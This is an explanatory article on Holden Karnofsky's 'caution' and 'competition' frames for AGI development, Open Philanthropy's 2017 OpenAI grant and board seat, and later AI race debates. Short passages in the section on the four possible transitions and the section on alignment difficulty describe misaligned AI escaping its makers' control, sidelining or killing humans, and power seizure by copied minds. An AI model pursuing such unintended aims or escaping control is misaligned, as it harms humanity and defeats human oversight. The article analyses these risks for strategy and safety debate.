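# Open Philanthropy and effective altruists on competition versus caution in AGI development

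## What are the "caution" and "competition" frames?

"Caution" and "competition" are two ways of thinking about how to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, where AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. People who take the caution frame worry most that someone will build advanced AI too fast or too carelessly, so they want more time and more coordination between developers. People who take the competition frame care most about which countries, companies or people get there first. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the two frames in 2021. Effective altruists have devoted money and careers to both approaches.

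Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its early members gave mostly to charities that fight poverty and disease. Many later came to think that the most is at stake in the long-run future, and that advanced AI may determine how it goes.

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, which Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, while working there. Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money for Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, four years before Karnofsky's essay on the two frames, so he was involved with AI companies as a funder as well as a commentator.

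### The most important century

The frames come near the end of "The Most Important Century", a series on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. The series centres on PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), an AI system or collection of systems that can do all the human work needed to advance science and technology. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, since his case requires only that AI can automate research, not that it can do everything.

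Karnofsky reasons that the number of minds working on new ideas limits the pace of invention, and the human population grows slowly. An AI researcher, however, is software that its owner can copy. If the copies are good enough to improve AI itself, more ideas lead to more and better copies, which lead to more ideas, and progress could become explosive. He expects the resulting inventions to include digital people, meaning human-like minds that run on computers, and a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. He thinks such a civilisation could be very stable, so whoever shapes its beginning might shape it permanently. On Cold Takes, he also argues from economic history that growth has sped up greatly over the long run and could not continue at its recent rate for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not hold enough atoms to support it.

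*How to make the best of the most important century?* introduces the frames. In it, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Someone who doubts the claims about galaxies can still find the frames useful, because they depend only on the premise that AI will quickly give somebody, or something, a great deal of power.

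### Four ways the change could go

Karnofsky builds the case for caution by ranking possible transitions, from worst to best.

1. Misaligned AI: AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Such systems might expand through space in pursuit of those aims, and sideline humans or kill them if they got in the way. Everything people value could go with them, whoever had built the system.
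2. Adversarial technological maturity: a world that already has very advanced technology and in which rival groups race or fight for control. The AI here does what its makers want. But a group that copies its AIs or digital people faster gains influence faster, so the hasty and careless could soon outnumber everyone else. One person, together with copies of that person, might end up ruling much of the galaxy permanently. Countries that suspected a rival of planning this would have a motive to attack early, and nobody can predict how a war with such technology would go.
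3. Negotiation and governance: countries plan ahead and agree on limits. Each might create only a certain number of digital people, under human rights protections and within its own region of space. Some such bargains would be far more just than others.
4. Reflection: countries coordinate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide together what they want the future to be. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a period the "Long Reflection".

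The order isn't strict, since Karnofsky allows that a struggle for control would be worse than misaligned AI if the winners deliberately inflicted suffering. He also admits that nobody knows how a Long Reflection would work or whether it could reach a fair result.

Still, if the ranking is roughly right, good outcomes depend on governments having time to negotiate and researchers having time to make AI safe. So a person in the caution frame might try to build trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of war. They might also oppose hawkish foreign policy, discourage governments and investors from spending heavily on AI research, and press AI companies to think hard before publishing or scaling up their work.

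### Who gets there first

The competition frame starts from the power that PASTA would give to whoever develops it first. If PASTA first appears in one country, that country's government will make many of the decisions about a flood of new technology, and the organisations that built it will have unusual influence over those decisions. It therefore matters whether the government is authoritarian, whether it understands the risks, and whether it would use the technology to entrench one group or leave options open and give the rest of the world time. Karnofsky says there is no government he feels great about when it comes to entrenching power, and he asks similar questions about companies.

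The competition frame is a strategy for the years before advanced AI exists. It differs from adversarial technological maturity, which is a condition the world might fall into afterwards. The strategy could even prevent that condition if one government got far ahead and then made a series of good decisions.

Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that actions that look important in one frame often "look actively harmful" in the other. If a democracy considers doubling its spending on AI research, someone in the competition frame will probably approve, because the money makes it less likely that a dictatorship leads, while someone in the caution frame will see fewer years left for safety research and diplomacy. In foreign relations, the first person tends to favour an adversarial stance toward rival powers, and the second a cooperative one. They also differ on whether to fund a lab run by unusually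 thoughtful people. In the competition frame, the aim is to speed that lab up, but in the caution frame, another fast lab leaves everybody less time, even if its intentions are good.

He also called the dichotomy a simplification. The most important complication is a mixed case, in which someone cares mainly about caution but still favours moving fast now, so that one country gains a large enough lead to slow down later and focus on avoiding misaligned AI. The plan is coherent, but it works only if the lead is real and rivals don't close it by speeding up in response. The leader must then recognise when to slow down, and must give up part of its advantage just when that advantage is most valuable. The same applies to companies.

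### Why competition might get too much weight

Karnofsky expected most people to drift toward the competition frame, and for poor reasons. He thought people find helping good guys beat bad guys more stirring than saving everyone from sloppy engineering, and are overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured lab or country is also much more lucrative and exciting than restraint. Misaligned AI is hard to explain because it sounds like science fiction and tends to make listeners think of *The Terminator*, whereas fear of falling behind a frightening rival needs no explanation.

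Karnofsky gives a reason to distrust the competition frame's appeal, especially to people who stand to gain from it, but a frame can be popular for bad reasons and still be correct. His direct argument for caution is that misaligned AI and adversarial technological maturity would be much worse than the alternatives, and that both have a real chance of happening. Even so, he put "serious weight on both frames" and remained unsure which was more helpful, or whether either was.

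In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (January 2023), Karnofsky described how the drift happens. Someone tries to persuade a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it in haste is dangerous. The friend accepts the claim about power first, because it is easier to understand, and then tries to make sure the right people build powerful AI as fast as possible. Karnofsky said he had seen something like this in several significant instances, but he gave no examples, so outsiders can't check. He worried most about national security circles, because he thought government culture was obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and comparatively uninterested in dangers that threaten all countries at once.

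That worry shaped his advice to governments a month later. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) urged them not to ramp up research on more capable AI, and to gather intelligence on what other countries' systems could do. He thought a government that knew its rival was not close could avoid an unnecessary race.

### How hard is alignment?

How much weight each frame deserves depends most on the difficulty of alignment, the technical problem of building powerful AI that does not end up with harmful aims of its own. If alignment is very hard, a rushed system will probably escape its makers' control whoever they are, so there is little point in winning. If it is easy, the winner gets a powerful tool that works as intended, and the winner's character matters a great deal. The winner's values shape the future only if the winner's AI does what the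 winner wants, so raising the chance of misalignment from 5% to 95% lowers the chance that those values count from 95% to 5%.

That sum assumes the chance of misalignment is the same for every builder, and the dispute over safety-focused companies is about this assumption. If a careful company would run a much lower risk than a careless one, then it matters who leads, even when alignment is hard, as long as it isn't hopeless. Someone concerned only with caution could therefore end up supporting one company in the race.

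Specialists disagree about the difficulty. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. It asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Answers ranged from under 5% to over 95%, with medians of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second. Most recipients worked at organisations that already took the risk seriously, and fewer than half replied, so the medians are a poor guide to the risk itself. The spread is harder to dismiss, because people who had spent years on the problem disagreed enough that racing looks sensible on some of their estimates and suicidal on others.

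Nobody knew whether transformative AI was ten years away or much further, whether it would go from weak to strong suddenly or gradually, or whether governments or private companies would do better at building it. It was also unclear what to hope a government would do with such an AI once it had one. Karnofsky concluded that it is very hard to say whether many actions, such as starting a new AI lab, make a good outcome more likely.

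A few things did seem to him worth doing under either frame:

- Technical research on alignment. His examples are training AI on human feedback, working out how AI systems reason, preventing extreme errors on images that someone has designed to fool them, and theoretical work on how a very advanced system could remain predictable in the ways that matter.
- Research on the open strategic questions.
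- Making governments and societies "nicer", with more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers, which he thought a safer bet than helping one country get ahead.
- Spreading these ideas and building communities of people who take them seriously, particularly people who work in AI labs and governments.

Karnofsky, the co-head of a large foundation, listed money last and wrote that even $1 trillion, sent to the right place, would not let everyone relax about alignment. The list is also less neutral than it looks, because concerned people who go to work for an AI lab may make it more careful, but they also make it more capable, and Karnofsky's own story about the friend shows how spreading ideas can backfire. In *Call to vigilance*, Karnofsky (2021) ended the series that September without the usual call to action, instead asking readers to take whatever robustly good steps they could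 and otherwise to put themselves in a position to help later.

### Racing through a minefield

Fifteen months later, Karnofsky (2022) considered the same choice from the position of a company close to building extremely powerful AI. *Racing through a minefield* compares AI developers to runners who all want to be ahead, on ground where a single mine could endanger all of them. A company that runs too fast may set off a mine, but if it runs too slowly, someone less careful may get ahead and set one off.

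In a companion piece, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky calls the danger of waiting "inaction risk", the chance that others deploy powerful, misaligned systems in the meantime. He weighs it against the risk of acting, the chance that the company's own system causes the catastrophe. In theory the company should deploy when holding back is riskier than going ahead, but its leaders must estimate both risks from poor information and will be tempted to believe that their own system is the safer one. Karnofsky wanted a high bar for knowingly deploying a dangerous system on these grounds, because any developer is apt to think the world would be better off if it acted first.

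Each risk can also increase the other. When two companies both want to slow down but fear the other won't, each one's haste raises the inaction risk for the other, and so seems to justify more haste. This is a coordination problem, because each company has reason not to hold back alone. Karnofsky's remedies include deals between companies, from sharing safety information to mergers, though companies would have to design these carefully to comply with antitrust law. He also wanted more alignment work than the market rewards, demonstrations of how dangerous AI systems are, and tight security around the trained systems. Governments might eventually monitor AI projects worldwide. He thought that once a company had systems it could be confident in, it should deploy them quickly to help defend against dangerous ones. Even if safety added only about 10% to the effort of a project, he found it nerve-racking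 that so many developers might skip it.

Most of these proposals belong to the caution frame, but they rest on a premise from the competition frame, that it matters who leads. Karnofsky sorts developers into cautious and incautious, and hopes that the cautious ones together can contain the rest. He thought that if the cautious developers gave up AI development entirely, the incautious ones would probably end up with the more powerful systems. On this view, caution is the quality to look for in a leader. The weak point is deciding which developers are cautious. Karnofsky had warned in 2021 that people would be overconfident about which organisations to trust, and a company's own staff are not the best judges of its caution. By 2025 he worked at Anthropic, a competitor in the race, and defended taking part in it in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities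 to make AI safer*.

### The frames applied to countries

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, released "Situational Awareness", a book-length manuscript that, as Lawfare reported, predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* combined the competition frame with the mixed case. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to reach it before China. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side would gain too much by breaking out of it. He argued that a two-year lead would let America "cash in" part of it on safety, perhaps by delaying six months at a critical moment, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. Deogin replied on the Effective Altruism Forum in July with *Against Aschenbrenner*, which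 drew on Nathan Sears's research into how great powers had dealt with threats to all of humanity, such as nuclear weapons. Sears found that they tended to fail when they put national survival ahead of humanity's. Deogin doubted that a government that had mobilised for a race would ever feel safe enough to use its lead for caution. The Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb project had failed, and Americans later feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. A commenter saw Karnofsky's two frames in the disagreement. The historical cases are a reason not to assume that a leader will slow down, but they are few, and they do not show that a treaty would hold. Deogin had some sympathy with the objection that Aschenbrenner's timetable would leave too little time to negotiate one, but replied that even a temporary pause would provide some.

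## What did Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI achieve?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab little more than a year old. The foundation would pay $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI had first approached it about money for safety research. The foundation responded by proposing this arrangement, which let OpenAI spend the money on any of its work.

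The grant put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board for about four and a half years. The money probably did little to speed OpenAI up, though the main source for that claim is the man who provided the money. It is harder to tell whether his seat changed what OpenAI did, because boards meet in private and the people who know have said little.

### Why the foundation wanted a seat

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. It looked for groups in industry that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind fitted best. Such groups could give safety researchers a good place to work and make their subject respectable. They would also help shape the policy debate if transformative AI seemed close.

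The foundation thought work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important in that case. OpenAI would then have far more influence than organisations that worked on risk without building advanced AI. The foundation could justify the grant without believing that AI would come so soon, because it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

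It also doubted that anyone could plan ten or more years ahead. A grant for one line of research helps only if that research turns out to matter, while a person inside a leading lab can respond to whatever happens. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy explained at length why OpenAI might matter, and that forecast has held up well. But it said little about how one director would win an argument with the people running the lab. A board seat is useful in an emergency only if the director still holds it and has enough power to act.

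Open Philanthropy expected arguments with OpenAI. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly to reduce the risks. The foundation thought this might work, but might also backfire if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the foundation's view, and the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

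The people making that judgement had close ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed these ties. It also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in choosing OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs that mattered. The advisers may well have been right, but they were not independent, since at least two of them worked at OpenAI.

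### What OpenAI gained besides money

The grant was far larger than any the foundation had given to groups that worked only on AI risk. One of these was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. MIRI had received $500,000 in 2016, a sixtieth of what OpenAI got. In October 2017 the foundation gave it another $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of OpenAI's grant, which also covered three years.

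Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disagreed with people who thought $30 million was a low price for a board seat because it was only 3% of the $1 billion in funding that OpenAI's backers had announced. Hoffman argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. Hoffman worried that someone deciding a year later where to put resources for AI safety would take the grant as an endorsement, because many effective altruists gave where the foundation gave.

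A commenter called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone connected to both organisations, replied that OpenAI did not need anybody's blessing because it already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him the board seat for free, but charged for it to make refusing other groups easier. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true, but answered that OpenAI could have got the advice without a donation by asking Karnofsky to come and talk.

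The foundation's treatment of MIRI supports Hoffman on one point. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explains that the foundation kept its 2016 grant small partly because a large one might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended. It worried less about this the following year, after making more grants in the field. So it knew that people read its grants as signals, and it can hardly have thought that they wouldn't read a $30 million grant that way.

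How much harm the grant's implied endorsement of OpenAI did depends on who acted on it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was probably the best grant the foundation had made, but saw the endorsement as its main possible downside because it might have led effective altruists to take jobs at OpenAI. The commenter guessed that employees with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money had done very little by comparison. But the commenter did not think the grant explained why most of them worked there. Nobody can check these guesses, but skilled staff plausibly mattered more to OpenAI than $10 million a year.

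### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

Hoffman thought the grant was a mistake whether or not it was large enough to help OpenAI grow. If it was, the foundation was helping to expand a lab that he believed increased the risk from AI, and if it wasn't, the foundation had given away its endorsement. Someone who favors caution in AGI development would worry most about the first possibility.

The 3% figure understates the grant's share of OpenAI's funding, because most of the $1 billion never reached the nonprofit. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million in total from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), so the foundation gave about 80% as much as he did. If OpenAI's total includes the grant, the grant was a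 little under a quarter of everything the nonprofit raised.

Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied the money with Tuna, denied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the grant had sped OpenAI up. After going back to correspondence from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the odds that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that the other early donors might have given more. He hoped that the foundation's involvement had slowed things down.

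OpenAI's own history fits part of this account. OpenAI (2024) says that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and that by that summer its leaders and Musk had agreed on a for-profit as the next step. With those plans, OpenAI would have looked for investors whether or not a foundation gave it $10 million a year. But critics of the grant could accept that OpenAI already existed when the grant arrived and still argue that the money let it achieve more, sooner.

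Another commenter in the thread made that case by comparing research that advances the state of the art, which depends partly on luck, to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for a model impressive enough to attract much larger sums. The grant pays for 30 draws. The chance that they all fail is about 74% (0.99^30), so a lab with no other money gains about a 26% chance of success. A richer lab gains less, because it would probably have won anyway.

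| Money the lab already has | Chance of a win without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 |

The $100 million case is closest to what OpenAI's nonprofit raised from everyone else. On these invented odds, the grant would have noticeably improved OpenAI's chances, but OpenAI would more likely than not have succeeded without it. The $300 million case fits better if OpenAI could have found other money when it needed to.

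Moskovitz believed it could have, and called the urn a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and seen it raise several rounds of funding on an exciting story and modest milestones. By the time its money ran out, OpenAI would have needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million at whatever valuation investors would accept, rather than a success worth $1 billion.

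This is a good reply to the idea that a lab's funding depends on one breakthrough. Moskovitz also said that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on up to $1 billion from its original funders, but this is less convincing because they gave so little of it. He was also defending a use of his own fortune. The urn has a different weakness because it measures whether a lab ever succeeds, while the complaint about the grant is that success came too soon. A small speed-up seems the most likely result, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 must have had a much larger effect.

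### Karnofsky's years on the board

When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed the remaining directors as Karnofsky and three of the lab's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Karnofsky was still a director when OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, probably the most important decision of his time on the board. By the end of 2020 he was one of eight directors, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which is based on the nonprofit's filings and archived web pages.

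Moskovitz described Karnofsky's role as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure what else anyone could legally share, and pointed out that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. A forum commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the grant had led to positive changes, but that a non-disclosure agreement kept her from describing them. Outsiders can't check this second-hand account.

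Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). His work is weak evidence that the board seat made a difference, because he was already an OpenAI researcher when the foundation announced the grant.

Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a news report that researchers who went on to form Anthropic had first asked the board to push Altman out, and left when that failed. Karnofsky was a director at the time, and his former housemate Dario Amodei was one of Anthropic's founders. The foundation had hoped that a board seat would help make OpenAI a good home for safety research, but whatever Karnofsky did in the dispute, some of the people best placed to do that research left.

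Their departure also led him to resign from the board in autumn 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI did not announce his resignation at the time and the exact date is unknown, but Loeber found that his name disappeared from its website between October and November.

### Helen Toner and the dismissal of Sam Altman

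On 8 September 2021 OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner was joining its board. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber infers from this connection and the timing that Karnofsky picked Toner to replace him. A reader of the timeline objected that the foundation's deal for a seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but could not have forced the board to accept her. Loeber's inference is reasonable, but even if it is correct, Toner was not on the board as the foundation's agent.

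On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. The four remaining directors were Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. If Toner had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three against three. So if Karnofsky did choose her, the 2017 grant helped decide who had a pivotal vote six years later.

When she resigned from the board later that month, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company", and denied that the directors had acted to slow AI down, which many people had assumed. In an interview the following May (Hetzner 2024), she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

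Former directors gave similar reasons in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They testified that the board removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that he believed he was completely trustworthy. The suit concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, not Open Philanthropy's grant. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but that outcome did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

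In his deposition for the same lawsuit, Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in the days after the dismissal. He said he opposed the idea and the others viewed it more favourably. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Loeber had complained the day after the dismissal that directors with links to Open Philanthropy also had an indirect link to one of OpenAI's main competitors.

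Altman returned as chief executive within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, the two wrote in the *Economist* in May 2024 that "even with every advantage", self-governance of the kind OpenAI had tried would not be enough. Their experience counts against the theory behind the grant. The foundation had hoped in 2017 that someone inside OpenAI could respond to unforeseen events, but when a majority of the board did so in 2023, its decision lasted less than a week.

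In September 2026, Christiano, who was also named in the 2017 disclosure, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs safety at the company, and became a member of its safety and security committee. He attends meetings of the company's own board as a non-voting observer. He had by then worked on AI safety for the US government, so his appointment can be explained without the grant.

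### How the foundation planned to judge the grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to the foundation's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how far the foundation agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks of AI. It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, to decide whether to renew the grant. The grant page gives no results from these reviews.

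OpenAI plainly passed the second test. It was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, according to KTVU. The answer to the third probably got worse, since Dario Amodei, one of the foundation's advisers, had left OpenAI to start a competitor. There is little public evidence on the first. One forum commenter thought the grant had proved worthwhile when OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. But Karnofsky had left the board almost two years earlier, and another commenter pointed out that 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023 would be a tiny fraction of what it had by 2027.

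In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a 2023 interview some months before Altman's dismissal, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the risk that his grants did harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad, but he called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to give the foundation a part in early decisions. He said this had brought benefits but did not specify them. Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

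Earlier in the same interview, he told Patel that his job was to find ten things to try and let nine "fail embarrassingly", in case the tenth succeeded enough to make up for them. That is a fair defence of a grant that achieves nothing, but it is weaker for one that may have helped a lab build dangerous technology sooner, because such a grant can do more harm than losing the money.

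## Would the race slow down if safety-minded people left it?

Karnofsky thinks the race would slow down only a little if safety-minded people left it, and that the world would be worse off. He gave his reasons in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, six months after he joined Anthropic, and published that October. He said many people who fear AI think it is wrong in itself to work for a company that is trying to win. They picture a race in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He would accept their moral conclusion if that picture were right. He compared that situation to littering, where you should do whatever would make the world better if everyone who thinks like you did it too.

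But he thinks the picture "explains almost nothing" about AI risk, because too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the danger and some may not care. If Anthropic dropped out, these rivals would be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and could hire more of the people who want to work at the frontier.

He then imagined everyone who shares his fears staying away from AI companies and from any work that makes AI more capable. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slower progress, but he judged that the loss would outweigh the gain, because the people who left could no longer do what he thinks only a competitive company can do, such as making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. His argument depends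 on how slight the slowdown would be, but he gave no figures for it.

In the interview, Karnofsky still held much of what he wrote in 2021, when he feared that people would overrate competition. He still found the situation terrifying, and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. He saw no way to bring the risk down to a low level unless governments put every company under the same rules. But his account of why developers hurry has changed. In 2022 he described two companies that would each like to slow down and speed up only because they fear each other. By 2025 he thought this described too few companies to matter. The later view gives less reason to hope for a deal between companies and more reason to want a careful company near the front. That conclusion also suits Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic, and he told the interviewer that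 he was not a neutral party.

### A slowdown that one side doesn't want

The situation that Karnofsky rejects is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race or hold back. The table ranks the outcomes by each company's preference, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rankings don't measure how much better one outcome is than another.

| Outcome | Careful company | Rival in a prisoner's dilemma | Eager rival |
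|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the careful company races | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | 4 | 4 |

When the careful company faces the prisoner's dilemma rival, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, when both could have had 3. An agreement to hold back would help them both if each could check on the other, but that is hard to do with AI. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic has argued that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever kept going in secret could inherit the lead.

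The eager rival differs only in preferring that both race rather than both hold back, perhaps because its leaders think the danger is small or expect to win. A joint slowdown would take it from 3 to 2, so it refuses. The only change it would welcome is for the careful company to hold back alone. The careful company would never agree to that, so no voluntary agreement makes both better off.

This is a fair model of what Karnofsky believes, but it shows a gap in his argument. He supports his view by saying that rivals would be pleased if Anthropic left. In the table, both kinds of rival are pleased when the careful company drops out, one moving from 2 to 4 and the other from 3 to 4. Both kinds also race, so neither racing nor being pleased shows which kind a rival is. They would behave differently only if someone offered them a slowdown that bound everybody.

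The real race also has far more than two players. With many companies, one withdrawal matters less, but one refusal can spoil a deal among all the others. Real companies can also slow down by degrees or trade concessions, and a government can impose a slowdown without the eager rival's consent. A bad enough accident could also persuade the eager rival's leaders that a race is worse than they had thought, which would turn the second game into the first.

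### Did safety-minded people start the race?

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have been real a few years earlier. The main companies in 2019 were OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic joined them in 2021. Their leaders all worried about AGI, so if one company had slowed down, the others might have followed. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a mass withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed progress more than one today, though still only moderately, because other people were close to noticing what AI could do. He also thought the extra time would have been worth less, since hardly anyone was ready to use it.

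Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the same point about the 2023 proposals for a pause. He argued that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is reasonable for laboratory research, but in 2021 Karnofsky had also wanted time for governments to negotiate, and they could have started without better models.

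In an openly one-sided post on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, a critic argued more harshly that Anthropic's founders had acted from the beginning as "moderate accelerationists" who greatly sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. One reader agreed that the release of GPT-3 had brought advanced AI closer without directly helping safety, but saw an indirect benefit in having companies that were aware of the risk leading AI development.

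The critics' best point is that Karnofsky takes the existence of many eager rivals as given, when safety-minded researchers may have helped attract them by showing what large models could do. If so, "others will build it anyway" was less true when those researchers first relied on it, and became truer because they acted on it. Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a company in the lead has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument is weaker as a case for leaving now, because investors and competitors will still know what they have learned if Anthropic's staff leave. It is mainly a reason to be wary when the same people forecast that their next step will make little difference to the pace.

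Another objection relies on some decision theorists' advice to choose as if choosing for everyone who thinks the same way. Karnofsky answered that eager rivals don't think as he does, so his leaving would be no evidence of what they would do. He is right, but other safety-minded people and some investors do think as he does. One investor in AI companies accepted the criticism on these grounds while insisting that AI would have arrived without the investor's own money. The right way to meet this objection is Karnofsky's thought experiment, in which everyone who agrees with him leaves at once. The answer then depends on how much all those people and their money speed up AI development, which nobody has measured.

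In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark divided people concerned with AI safety into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so its own company or country should build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. In his description, Camp A leans towards voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those that keep a medicine off the market until it has passed clinical trials. Companies could keep building powerful tools that people can control, but they couldn't build superintelligence until someone could show that it met the standards.

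Camp B has a good answer to the problem of an eager rival, because a law would bind the rival without its agreement. Karnofsky fits neither camp, since he works for a company in the race and also wants binding rules. He can consistently do both unless taking part makes the rules less likely. Some members of the Effective Altruism Forum suspect that it does, and complain that most of the movement's money and influence is in Camp A because of investments in Anthropic. But in a small poll of forum users, with 39 votes, 13% were for never building AGI, 26% for a pause now and 21% for a pause if some event or threshold called for it, while only 5% were for speeding ahead in a safe American lab. No large donors took part, so the poll can't settle whether most of the money is in Camp A.

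### What AI leaders said in 2026

Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that the heads of other companies might privately share his fears. Tegmark had met at least one employee of a leading company who wanted to sign a public statement on superintelligence but feared it would hurt their career. Karnofsky doubted that there were many such people. He said he would have "egg on my face" if everyone turned out to secretly want a slowdown, and that he would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China.

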